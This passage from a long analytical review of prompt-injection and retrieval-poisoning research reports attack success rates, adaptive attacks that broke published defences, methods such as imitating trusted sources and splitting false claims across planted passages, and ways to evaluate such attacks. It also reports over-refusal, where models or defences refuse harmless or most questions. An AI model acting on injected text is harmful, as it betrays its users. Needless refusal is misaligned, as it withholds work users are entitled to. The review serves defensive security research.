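| Guo and colleagues: internal injection set | OpenAI | Fixed attacks, no added safeguard | 56% before training, 0% after |
| Guo and colleagues: CyberSecEval 2 | OpenAI | Fixed attacks, no added safeguard | 12% before, 9% after |
| Guo and colleagues: human attackers, general rules | OpenAI, with paid attackers | 33 attempts per task before training, 52 after; no added safeguard | 36% of tasks before, 12% after |
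| The same, with a monitor | OpenAI, with paid attackers | 43 attempts per task; a second copy checks responses | 7% of tasks after training |
| Ye and colleagues: plain request in a web page | Outside researchers | No revision | 0–2%, but 26% on gpt-oss-20b |
| Ye and colleagues: with imitation of a trusted source | Outside researchers | No revision | 56–70% |

These rates are for particular models and attacks, and none of the models is among the newest. In the tests that followed the public e-mail contest, success also varied widely with the model and the attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the later GPT-5.6 is better at resisting direct injection, in which the hostile text comes from the user. That improvement may not carry over to retrieved pages.

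Written reminders may also help less when a model has been better trained. Guo and colleagues tried adding the hierarchy to the system message, repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked one, and having a second model run several checks. Repeating the instruction was one of the measures that helped the original GPT-5 Mini but slightly reduced its capability. On the trained model, such additions improved robustness slightly but reduced capability more, and some made both worse.

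### Labels and style

Ye and colleagues explain the jump from about 2% to 56% or more by arguing that models infer where text comes from largely by how it sounds. The software labels each piece of text as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself, and an attacker can't change those labels. But if a command in a web page resembles something a user would write, they argue, the model can still treat it as having the user's authority.

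To test this, researchers built a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate which source the model has assigned to each word. They trained it on identical passages with different labels so that it couldn't rely on the wording. They then labelled real users' messages as tool output. In four open models, the probe still gave this text a 76–88% probability of being the user's and at most a 20% probability of being a tool's.

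The probe's readings also correlated with attack success. In 1,000 attempts, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a request to send out a file. The attack worked in 2% of the attempts in which the model's internal activity was least like its response to a user, and in 70% of those in which it was most like it. Only the text around the request varied between pages, so the content of the request can't explain the difference.

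The surrounding text could have had effects besides making the request look more like a user's, such as making it more plausible. Ye and colleagues report that the relationship holds among texts that claim the same source, which partly answers this objection. In a more direct test, they paired harmful requests with text imitating a trusted source. When they reworded that text to remove the imitation but keep its argument, the success rate of the requests fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that style matters, though the test used chat requests, not retrieved pages.

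Ye and colleagues conclude more broadly that models resist injections because they have learned known attacks, not because they recognise where an instruction comes from. Their evidence supports a more limited claim, since the probes cover only open models of up to about 120 billion parameters and show that style can override a label, not that the label never has any effect. Some earlier behavioural studies are consistent with the broader conclusion. In studies that Ye and colleagues cite, including *Control Illusion* (2025), moving an instruction from one source to another often left the output unchanged. Guo and colleagues, however, found that their training improved resistance to attacks that impersonate a system message, including attacks that were not in the training data. It is unclear whether their model learned to recognise sources or just a wider range of tricks, and probes like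 those of Ye and colleagues could help settle the question.

### Three reasons for not complying

When a model does not carry out an injected instruction, it may have treated the page as having no authority, refused because the act looked harmful or resembled a known attack, or tried to comply and failed. An injection rate counts all three as failed attacks, but the three offer different protection.

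A model that treats retrieved text as having low authority is protected against injected requests whatever their content, including the harmless-looking link in the summary. If the model refuses only because a request looks harmful, it has no protection against requests that look harmless. Such refusals can also get in the user's way, because a model that treats every upload as suspicious will do the same with uploads the user wants. Some models don't follow an injected instruction simply because they aren't capable enough. When someone installs a more capable model, the injection rate can rise even though nobody has weakened a defence.

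Simple variations of a test can help to tell the reasons apart. Suppose a model ignores a difficult, harmful-looking request in a retrieved page. The tester can replace it with an easy, harmless one, or have the user make the original request directly:

| Reason the model did not comply | Easy, harmless request in the page | Original request, made by the user |
|---|---|---|
| It recognised low authority | Still ignores it | Carries it out |
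| The act looked harmful | Carries it out | Refuses |
| It was unable to do the task | Carries it out | Tries and fails |

These reasons can combine, so real results are harder to attribute to any one of them. In Chang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o may have failed to run the malicious script because it was cautious about harm, as they suggest. But it also rarely gave the attacker's fixed answer, a single word that was neither dangerous nor difficult to produce. A better explanation there is that the model kept to the user's actual question. The small models that Zhou and colleagues tested, by contrast, may sometimes have tried to obey and failed.

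Guo and colleagues designed their training to avoid this confusion. They kept the tasks easy, so that a failure would mean the model had mishandled a conflict rather than lacked the skill for the task. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as a question about a password the system message had declared not to be confidential, and counted a refusal as a failure. When they left these examples out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94% to 96%, but the model refused too much. Its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95% to 83%, and its helpfulness on the safety tests fell from 77% to 61%.

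### False facts give no orders

A model that treats the Tim Cook paragraph as information, as the Model Spec requires, can still repeat its false claim. Ye and colleagues describe a tool's output as content that a model should incorporate but never obey, and a false-evidence payload succeeds if the model only incorporates the false report.

The training examples show the same limit. In Wallace and colleagues' main example, a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won their game. One search result contains an instruction to e-mail the conversation to an attacker, and another gives the score as 121–105. The trained model ignores the instruction and reports the score. If the attacker had planted a wrong score instead, the model could have followed the instruction hierarchy and still given a wrong answer.

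## Does a low injection rate hold up against repeated and adapted attacks?

Most of the injection rates above come from one attempt per case, using text the researchers wrote in advance. An attacker can also wait for more people to ask questions, plant more passages or revise a text that has failed. If a model's injection rate stays low despite this, the model itself is hard to influence. If the rate rises, the earlier attacks were weak or succeeded only in getting the text retrieved.

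### One passage, many exposures

Suppose a model acts on a poisoned passage with probability p each time it reads it, and each exposure is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in n exposures is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An injection rate of 2% gives 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, over 100 exposures.

| Injection rate per exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
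| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 89% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. A model might always follow the passage's instructions in 2% of situations, such as one particular kind of request, and never in any other. Its measured injection rate would also be 2%. But a user who repeated the same request 100 times would trigger the attack either every time or never, so the chance of at least one success would stay at 2%.

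Even then, the chance of at least one success is 87% if the exposures come from 100 different situations picked at random, because the chance that none of them falls in the vulnerable 2% is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A passage on a popular website may be retrieved for thousands of different requests, but one aimed at a single employee's weekly report is retrieved for much the same request each time, so repetition may add little to its chance of success.

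The average injection rate is the same whether an attack succeeds by chance or its success depends on the situation. To distinguish the two, a tester has to run each situation several times and keep the results separate. If success is a matter of chance, the attack will work occasionally in most situations. If it depends on the situation, the attack will work nearly every time in a few of them and never in the others.

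### Published rates for repeated attempts

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its Claude models over several attempts per scenario. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Opus 4.5 rates, which come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives them for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The last column applies the formula above to the single-attempt rate.

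| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect-injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, indirect-injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

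All the reported rates are below the prediction, as expected if some scenarios are harder to attack than others. The Opus 4.5 figures fit a simple mixture in which each attempt works 7.5% of the time in 63% of scenarios and never works in the other 37%, which gives expected rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures would fit these three numbers equally well, but full independence does not fit them.

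The two accounts differ noticeably only after many attempts. At a rate of 0.2% per attempt, both give a total of about 2% or 3% over 15 attempts, so we can't tell from the Opus 5 figures whether its rate would level off or keep climbing.

The Opus 4.6 results also depended heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded. With the graphical interface, safeguards outside the model lowered the final attack success rate from 78.6% to 57.1%. These percentages are consistent with 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, so the test may have been small.

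A public contest gives more direct evidence that attempts are not independent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The researchers then reran a selection of the successful attacks. On the Claude and GPT models, which had the lowest success rates, at least half of these attacks worked again on the same model. If success were only luck, a rerun would have worked about as rarely as any other attempt. Success evidently depends largely on how well the text suits the model and the situation, but chance also matters, since many reruns failed.

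The successes were also unevenly spread. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios, an average of about 320 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers would be expected to succeed at least once in about 80% of the scenarios. They succeeded in only 13 of the 37 (35%). Attackers could choose which scenarios to attack, so uneven effort may explain part of the difference.

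### Attacks aimed at both stages

The near-gibberish passages of Zhong and colleagues were built only to be found, so their low injection rate shows little about the model's resistance. A joint attack tries to raise exposure and injection together, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, write its objective as a product:

chance that the search returns the planted texts × chance that the model then gives the target answer

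An adapted attack tries to maximise the product in the identity from the first section, but a change that raises one factor can lower the other. Adding a false claim to a document changes its embedding and can lower its ranking, while choosing words only for their similarity to the query can make the text unreadable.

SilentRetrieval, the attack by Qian that reached the model's prompt for 76.8% of questions, handles this in two steps. It first edits a genuine passage so that it will still rank well after an addition, while limiting how unnatural the wording becomes. A language model then adds a sentence with the false claim. When Qian skipped the first step, the document reached the top ten for only 38.2% of questions instead of 84.6%, and the attack's success rate fell from 57.5% to 14.7%. As a share of retrieved cases, success fell from about 68% to 38%, so the first step seems to have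 helped both to get the document retrieved and to change the answer once it was.

The second part of that conclusion is weakly supported, because 14.7% is below the 21.3% baseline for documents without a false claim. Differences between rates this low therefore mean little.

In Qian's comparison, the older joint attack, Joint-GCG, had a higher success rate than SilentRetrieval, succeeding on 62.8% of questions, but it produced less natural text. A simple filter for improbable wording caught 94.2% of Joint-GCG's documents and 8.7% of SilentRetrieval's. If the filter caught effective and ineffective documents equally often, it would cut Joint-GCG's success rate to about 4% and SilentRetrieval's only to about 52%.

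Qian needed full access to the search model to prepare the documents. The same documents reached the top ten for 64.7% of questions on average against five other search models, including two commercial ones, and the attack succeeded on 39.3%. Most of the drop in success came from the search step. Qian used four older answering models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the attack's success rates ranged from 48.6% to 57.5%. Some attacks failed on well-known constants such as the speed of light, where the models kept to what they had learned in training.

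*RIPRAG* (Xi, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the target system's components. The researchers trained a small language model to write poisoned documents. They planted the documents, asked the target question and rewarded the small model when the system gave the attacker's answer, with a second reward for making documents similar to the question. The systems they attacked were built on GLM4-9B, Qwen3-8B, InternLM2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and read ten search results. With one planted document per question, success rates ranged from 35% to 100%, compared with 15–60% for the attack by Zou and colleagues.

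The main experiments don't give a separate retrieval rate, so it is unclear which stage improved. In a test on Natural Questions with three planted documents, removing the reward for similarity reduced success from 72% to 9%, while removing the reward for a successful attack reduced it to 48%. The drop to 9% could mean that the search stopped finding the documents, or that training barely improved the writer, since an untrained writer rarely succeeds and so rarely receives the reward for success.

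Xi and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which they told a language model whether each attempt had worked and asked it to improve the text. With one document, this succeeded on 33–75% of questions, so feedback from the target helps even without special training. But the attacker must plant documents and query the system many times, and Xi and colleagues acknowledge that rate limits, monitoring or moderation of new documents could prevent this.

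InceptionRAG is the clearest example of an attack that changes what happens after retrieval. It splits a false claim across two passages, neither of which states the false answer. In the paper's example, one passage says that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic tournament, and the other says that the winner of that tournament also won the 2018 World Cup. A model given both passages can wrongly conclude that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup.

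Both passages reached the top ten results in 95–100% of cases, and rephrasing the questions made almost no difference. On Natural Questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two passages alone succeeded on 42% of questions. Adding wording chosen to make the model trust and connect them raised success to 88%. Retrieval was already close to its maximum, so almost all of the increase must have come from a higher injection rate.

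Much of that increase may come from repetition, however. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 25 queries per question to find wording that worked. When they used the same wording for every question, the success rate was only 50%, the same as with randomly chosen wording. The 88% is therefore closer to a success rate for the best of several attempts than for a single exposure. Successes took 1.6 to 4.1 queries on average, far fewer than the e-mail contest's entrants needed.

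The attacker needs no access to the system's internals, but must submit the question with the planned passages and see the answer. The attack worked better on more capable models. Llama-2-7B gave the false answer on 46% of questions, perhaps because it often failed to connect the two passages. Upgrading to a more capable model could therefore raise the injection rate, as it could with difficult instructions.

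These results and those from the chunk-aware attack CRCP suggest that the large gaps in early tests of false evidence came mostly from the attacks. The results are less informative about instructions to an agent, because all of these attacks are designed to produce a wrong answer to a question.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of the defence or feedback from it. Most of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection, but some were designed to stop users from misusing a model. In the automated attacks, a program proposes texts, scores the results, keeps the best and tries again. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

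Meta SecAlign, the model trained to separate data from instructions, had an attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of agent tasks, but the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. StruQ failed in every case tested. For two defences that use only the prompt, spotlighting and repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, the attack success rate rose from as little as 1% to above 95%. Three of four detectors let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

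The 2% is how often a text written in advance works, while the 96% is how often an attacker who keeps revising finds a text that works. The gap therefore reflects both better attacks and more attempts. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks succeeded in at most 8.5% of attempts against any of the 13 models, one of which was a Meta SecAlign model with 70 billion parameters. Even with a rate that low per attempt, an attacker who keeps trying can almost always succeed eventually.

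Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power because they wanted to learn whether the defences could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They mostly tested each defence alone, and the hostile text always reached the model. Their results are strong evidence against claims of near-zero risk, but they don't give the injection rate that a company should expect from ordinary attackers.

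Most attacks on the defence MELON succeeded even when they were designed without explicit knowledge of how it worked. MELON runs the model a second time with a different task and compares its actions. It failed against 76% of these attacks, and against 95% of those designed with full knowledge of the defence. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

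An earlier contest shows how quickly such results can become outdated. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. About 62,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers turned the best attacks into a benchmark. One attempt was enough to make most models of the time break their rules in 20–60% of scenarios, and ten attempts were enough in nearly all of them.

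Later Claude models did so well on this benchmark that Anthropic replaced it, according to TechFeed. An unofficial summary, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, reports an attack success rate of 0.1% against Claude Mythos Preview after one attempt, and still near zero after 100. The models have probably improved, but known attacks also become a weaker test once developers can train against them. Dziemian and colleagues gave each company the attacks that had worked on its models so that it could improve their resistance.

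The figures for Opus 4.8 illustrate how much the success rate depends on the attacker. On the newer fixed benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded. VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, an automated attacker that adapted its texts succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. The settings differ, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. But all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6, an earlier model, failed in its own coding test, and it is more likely that the test became harder than that the newer model became weaker.

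The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is a large improvement on earlier results, but zero out of 129 is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2% in such scenarios. OpenAI said in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the same article.

The ranking of the models is more stable than their injection rates. Dziemian and colleagues found that the ranking in their contest changed little over time, and that the Claude models were also the most resistant when the team reran successful attacks on every model. On the benchmark that Schneier on Security describes, attackers beat Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 16.5% for Muse Spark, the strongest model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These differences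 probably reflect the models and their training, but a figure such as 2.0% applies only to a particular set of attacks and number of attempts.

The 0.5% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 also depends on how the contest defined success. An attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide it from the user in its final reply. The more resistant models carried out the action in 1–3% of attempts, but for Opus 4.5 only about 24% of those cases also met the other conditions. The 1–3% figure is more relevant to a company that cares about the action whether or not the user notices.

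### What real attackers lack

Contests and laboratory attacks may overstate the risk because they give the attacker unusual advantages. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, entrants could read the whole conversation up to the attack, they knew exactly which action they had to cause, and their text always reached the model. The researchers therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate for ordinary use.

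In a RAG system, the search must also retrieve the attacker's passage. Suppose the injection rate is 2% but the passage reaches the prompt for only one question in ten. End-to-end success is then 0.2% per question, and the chance of at least one success over 100 independent questions is 18%, instead of the 87% in the first table. The passage can also reach the prompt less often as a collection grows, as it did in the tests by Chen, Wang and Zhang when users asked new questions on the same topic.

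Not knowing the search model is a weaker obstacle for an attacker. SilentRetrieval kept about three quarters of its retrieval rate on search models it wasn't prepared for, and RIPRAG and InceptionRAG don't need to know which model the system uses. They do need feedback, which an attacker can get by querying a public assistant. But an outsider who e-mails a company usually can't see what the company's internal assistant answers.

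An attacker who can't practise on the target may be able to practise on the same model elsewhere, because many companies build on models that anyone can use through a public service. Practising on a different model is less reliable. In the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues, the 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack, worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, but none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5.

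EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025, shows that a real product can be vulnerable at both stages. An outsider could send an employee an e-mail that Copilot might later retrieve for an unrelated work question. The text could then make Copilot leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything. The attacker didn't have to know the question in advance, because a long e-mail on many subjects had many chances to match one. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

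EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, so it proves that such an attack was possible but not how often criminals attempt one. Its method does weaken the argument that attackers are held back by not knowing the user's question, since covering many topics can partly make up for that. Dziemian and colleagues also note that an agent may process thousands of outside texts a day, so even a success rate well below 1% can matter if enough of those texts are hostile. No contest or benchmark measures how many are.

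## How should an evaluation measure retrieval and injection?

A company can't know how many hostile texts its system will read, but it can measure what happens to one at each stage. An end-to-end success rate doesn't show at which stage attacks fail. If an attack succeeds on 2% of questions, the search may almost never find the passage, or the model may read it every time and nearly always ignore it. A passage that ranked higher would succeed far more often in the first case, but no more often in the second.

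*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) records three yes-or-no outcomes for each attack: whether the search passes the poisoned document to the reranker, whether the reranker keeps it for the prompt, and whether the attack then works. A shortcut known as forced context skips the first two by placing the document directly in the prompt. That is a fair test of the model but says nothing about the search. An evaluation needs both kinds of test, and a clean run to compare them with:

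| Test | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clean collection, whole system | Clean baseline, correct answers, refusals | How the system behaves under attack |
| Poisoned collection, search and reranking only | Retrieval rate and exposure rate | Whether the model acts on the passage |
| Passage forced into the prompt | Injection rate on every question | Whether the search would ever find the passage |
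| Poisoned collection, whole system | Exposure, injection among exposed cases, end-to-end success | How the model would treat the passage on questions where the search missed it |

### Saving the final prompt

For every question, the tester should save the exact prompt the model received, because text can enter it without appearing in the list of search results. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about UK building rules. The system draws on text chunks and on a graph of facts that software extracts from the documents. A filter withheld the chunks of a genuine amendment that was not on the list of approved documents. In 14 of 16 measurable cases, the amendment's wording still reached the prompt through descriptions stored in the graph, which a log of retrieved chunks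 alone would not have shown. Planted text used the same route, and none of the system's three defences inspected it.

The log should also show whether the false claim or instruction itself reached the model, since the splitter may have put it in a chunk that wasn't retrieved. The tester can trace planted material without changing how it ranks by attaching an identifier to each chunk, outside the text.

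The test should start from the file that an attacker would supply. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in 16 kinds of content that an open-source agent framework might read, from web pages to calendar entries. Instructions hidden in special Unicode characters never fully succeeded when the researchers supplied the content as plain text, but succeeded in 25.5% of runs when the system extracted the text from a file. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) offers a benchmark for web content that covers every step from taking in the page to writing the answer, including how far a planted page moves in the search ranking.

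Ying and colleagues also kept a separate category for runs in which hostile text reached the model but had no effect that their rules could detect. These made up 21.6% of their 14,560 runs, and another 68.4% ended in an explicit refusal. A success rate alone would not distinguish either outcome from cases in which the text never reached the model.

### Forced context and natural retrieval

In the forced test, the tester adds the passage to the clean results for each question, always in the same position and in the form that the system's own splitter would produce. This can show that the model is vulnerable even if the search step happens to keep the passage from reaching it. In the natural test, the tester puts the document in the collection, rebuilds the index and runs the whole system.

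The two tests can give different injection rates. Suppose a forced test on 1,000 questions produces 150 successes, or 15%. In the natural test, the passage reaches the prompt for 200 of the 1,000 questions and succeeds on 60 of those, or 30%. Multiplying the 20% exposure rate by the 15% forced injection rate would predict an end-to-end success rate of 3%, but the actual rate is 6% (60 of 1,000).

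This may be because the search found the passage mostly for questions on which the collection had little accurate text to contradict a false claim. The tester can check this by looking up the forced results for the same 200 questions. If about 60 attacks succeeded there too, the choice of questions explains the gap. If only 30 did, something else about the natural prompts matters, such as the passage's position.

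The planted text must be identical in both tests. If the natural test uses a version reworded to rank better, a difference between the two injection rates could come from the wording or from the way the passage reached the prompt.

### Four answers to the same question

To judge a defence, a tester also needs to know how it changes individual answers. Dahal and Xiong save four answers to every question: with and without poison, and in each case with and without the defence. The question, the attacker's target, the answering model and its settings stay the same. They applied this to TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages, using 100 HotpotQA questions and an average of one planted passage per question. The table shows how many answers contained the attacker's target string:

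| | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean collection | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned collection | 60 | 60 |

TrustRAG left the total at 60 because it removed the target from 20 answers, which Dahal and Xiong call prevented failures, and added it to 20 others, which they call introduced failures. Counting only prevented failures would make TrustRAG appear to stop a third of the attacks (20/60). RobustRAG, in an adapted version called KeywordAgg, prevented 15 failures and introduced 15.

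Dahal and Xiong turn the four counts into three measures. As shares of all questions, they are:

N = prevented − introduced

H = target rate on clean questions with the defence − the same rate without it

Γ = N + H

Γ measures how much the defence shrinks the effect of poisoning. Poison raised the count by 43 (60 − 17) without TrustRAG and by 31 (60 − 29) with it, so Γ is 12 points. But N is zero and H is 12, so the whole difference comes from the target appearing more often with TrustRAG when nothing was poisoned. Γ is therefore misleading unless N, H and the raw counts appear beside it.

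The estimates are also imprecise because they are based on only 100 questions. The 95% interval for TrustRAG's net effect runs from −12 to +13 points. Dahal and Xiong calculated it by resampling groups of ten questions, because the questions in each group shared planted passages and so weren't fully independent.

### Mentioning a target and endorsing it

String matching can overstate how many failures a defence introduces. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 answers that had changed under TrustRAG. They confirmed 16 of the 20 failures that string matching had counted as prevented, but only six of the 20 it had counted as introduced. The other 14 answers were wrongly counted as failures because they mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting the poisoned evidence.

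A second language model, GPT-4o mini, then judged whether each answer endorsed the target. It could also return "uncertain", and the table gives those labels in brackets. All figures are out of 100 answers and come from poisoned collections with one planted passage per question.

| Defence | HotpotQA, string match | HotpotQA, endorsed | Natural Questions, string match | Natural Questions, endorsed |
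|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 (9) | 64 | 42 (11) |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 (10) | 46 | 7 (11) |
| KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 (13) | 42 | 20 (13) |
| Prompt urging caution | 72 | 61 (10) | 70 | 55 (13) |

On HotpotQA, TrustRAG looks useless when scored by string matching but very effective when scored by endorsement. On Natural Questions, changing the scoring rule reverses the ranking of TrustRAG and KeywordAgg.

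The prompt to be careful with unreliable evidence made results worse by either measure, and on HotpotQA it raised endorsement from 35 answers to 61. On the clean collection, the same prompt cut appearances of the target string from 17 to 4, so it would have looked helpful in a test without poison.

The uncertain labels don't overturn these comparisons. Even if all ten of TrustRAG's uncertain answers on HotpotQA were endorsements, its total would be 21, below the 35 firm endorsements without a defence. The cautious prompt's 61 exceeds the 44 that the undefended system could reach. On Natural Questions, the margins could be as small as two endorsements. The cautious prompt has at least 55 against at most 53 without a defence, and TrustRAG has at most 18 against at least 20 for KeywordAgg.

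All of this assumes that the judge's firm labels are right. Dahal and Xiong labelled 100 answers without seeing which method had produced them, and 95 of these had a defined target. The judge gave a firm label on 69 of the 95, and 64 of those labels matched the human ones. Dahal and Xiong had deliberately picked many difficult cases, so the agreement rate doesn't apply to ordinary answers. The judge was less reliable on whether an answer was correct, where 50 of its 68 firm labels matched the human ones.

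Because of that weakness, it is unclear how much TrustRAG harms answer quality, if at all. On 200 separate clean questions from HotpotQA, the judge couldn't determine whether TrustRAG's answer was correct in 147 cases, compared with 80 for the undefended system. A defence can lower endorsement by making answers vague, and these labels aren't enough to rule out that TrustRAG does so.

Dahal and Xiong adapted the defences to run in a common test system, so the scores may not hold for the original versions. Small implementation details can change the scores considerably. Because of an early error, the system saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's final response, which made the defence look much more effective than it was. The system counted 23 hits on HotpotQA instead of 60, and 26 instead of 91 with five planted passages per question. The raw records still contained the full responses, so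 Dahal and Xiong could correct the counts without running the models again.

A scoring rule can also miss an attack that worked. In the building-rules tests, He planted fabricated amendment notices. All 18 answers repeated them, but a rule that checked only for the required measurement marked many of them as correct.

### Counting refusals

A system that refuses every question has an attack success rate of zero. One study tested three layers of defence in every combination, and six of the seven combinations met the target for low attack success. Those that included a final check of the answer against its sources did so by refusing 69–80% of the poisoned questions, and they lowered accuracy on clean questions by up to 74 points. Filtering documents by origin did not measurably lower accuracy on clean questions in the configuration used.

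In the first batch of tests, the final check never found that a source contradicted an answer. It reported only that it could not confirm the answer, so the attack's low success rate was not evidence that the system had recognised false claims. Reporting the refusal rate separately for clean and poisoned questions would have shown this.

### Finding which passage caused the answer

A tester can check whether planted text caused a particular answer by removing the planted passages and running the model again. Dahal and Xiong used this control to trace 45 of 46 newly gained targets to the poison. They kept the other passages in their original order and did not fill the gaps, so the control shows whether an answer depended on the planted text, while the clean run shows what the system would have answered without the attack.

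They also kept one poisoned passage at a time. With one planted passage per question, a single passage was enough to reproduce 57 of the 60 hits, and with five per question, a single passage was enough for all 96. The attack therefore rarely needed a combination of passages, although planting more of them produced more hits.

A related test can identify attacks that need a combination of passages. For 311 HotpotQA questions, Dahal and Xiong planted a passage designed to mislead the model only alongside a particular genuine passage. They ran the model with both passages, with each alone and with neither, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The attack's target appeared in 27 answers, but only seven of these needed both passages. Both passages had reached the prompt for 149 questions, so the combination worked on about 2% of all questions and 5% of those 149.

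Testers should vary the number of planted passages because it can change whether a defence appears to work. Two of Dahal and Xiong's detectors looked for unusual contrasts among the search scores of the five retrieved passages. With one planted passage per question, each caught 59 of the 60 hits on HotpotQA. With five, neither caught any of the 96 hits. Planted passages then filled every place in the prompt, so presumably none stood out. Both tests used the same thresholds, set to flag about 1% of clean questions. Detection also collapsed with a different answering model and when planted and genuine passages had the same length limit.

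The number of planted passages also matters when the search already retrieves poison every time. In the building-rules tests, one planted passage per question was enough for that, yet attack success still rose as more were planted. A log that records only whether any poison was retrieved would not explain the rise.

### When poison pushes out a correct passage

When a search step returns only five chunks, each poisoned passage it retrieves pushes out another chunk. Suppose the only chunk naming OpenAI's real CEO ranks fifth, and the poisoned Tim Cook paragraph enters at the top. The correct chunk falls to sixth place and is left out of the prompt, so the model may fail to answer even if it ignores the Tim Cook paragraph. An evaluation that compares only clean and poisoned answers can't distinguish this displacement from persuasion.

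Dahal and Xiong's records suggest that it matters. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, they sorted the prompts by how much of the evidence needed for the correct answer they contained:

| Evidence for the correct answer in the prompt | Prompts | Answers containing the target | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| Some | 57 | 31 | 54% |
| None | 22 | 19 | 86% |

This is only a correlation. Even without poison, the search might have missed the evidence for some of these questions, and the questions may have been harder in other ways.

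*Beyond Explicit Refusals* studies "soft failures", fluent answers that tell the user nothing useful, and controls directly for lost evidence. Its system normally retrieves five passages but retrieves six in the attack tests, so the poisoned document doesn't displace any of the five clean passages. Any further damage then comes from what the document says, which the study calls context contamination, rather than from missing evidence, which it calls information starvation. The researchers also excluded questions that the clean system had failed to answer well, which removed between 5% and 33% of questions.

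With both controls in place, their attack still made Llama-2-7B give soft failures on 80% to 98% of questions, depending on the question set. Displacement therefore can't account for the attack's success. The researchers used the same language model to score answers while tuning the attack and when measuring the results. This could favour the attack, though they report similar findings with other judges.

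The extra place helps identify a cause, but it doesn't reproduce the risk in a system that retrieves only five passages, where displacement is part of the harm. A sixth place can also admit a poisoned document that would have ranked just outside the top five. A tester can run both versions. In another invented example, a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without poison, 50 under the normal attack and 60 when the poison has an extra place. About 20 of the lost answers are then due to the poison's content and about 10 to displacement. Replacing the poison with a harmless, irrelevant passage would test displacement on its own.

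Testing an attack with five planted passages requires five extra places in the retrieved list, so that the planted passages don't displace clean text. Dahal and Xiong ran a similar test on HotpotQA, doubling the number of retrieved passages from five to ten. With five planted passages per question, hits fell from 96 to 78, but with one they barely changed, from 60 to 59. We would expect this if much of the benefit of extra copies came from crowding out clean text, although the longer list may have had other effects.

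### Starting a task and finishing it

With an agent, the tester must also decide how far an attack has to get before it counts. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) built working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects, and planted instructions where an ordinary user could post. The user asked the agent to do something simple, such as comment on a post, while the attacker wanted it to do something harmful, such as delete a project or change the user's e-mail address. Combining 21 attacker goals with two user requests and two ways of writing the injection gave 84 tests.

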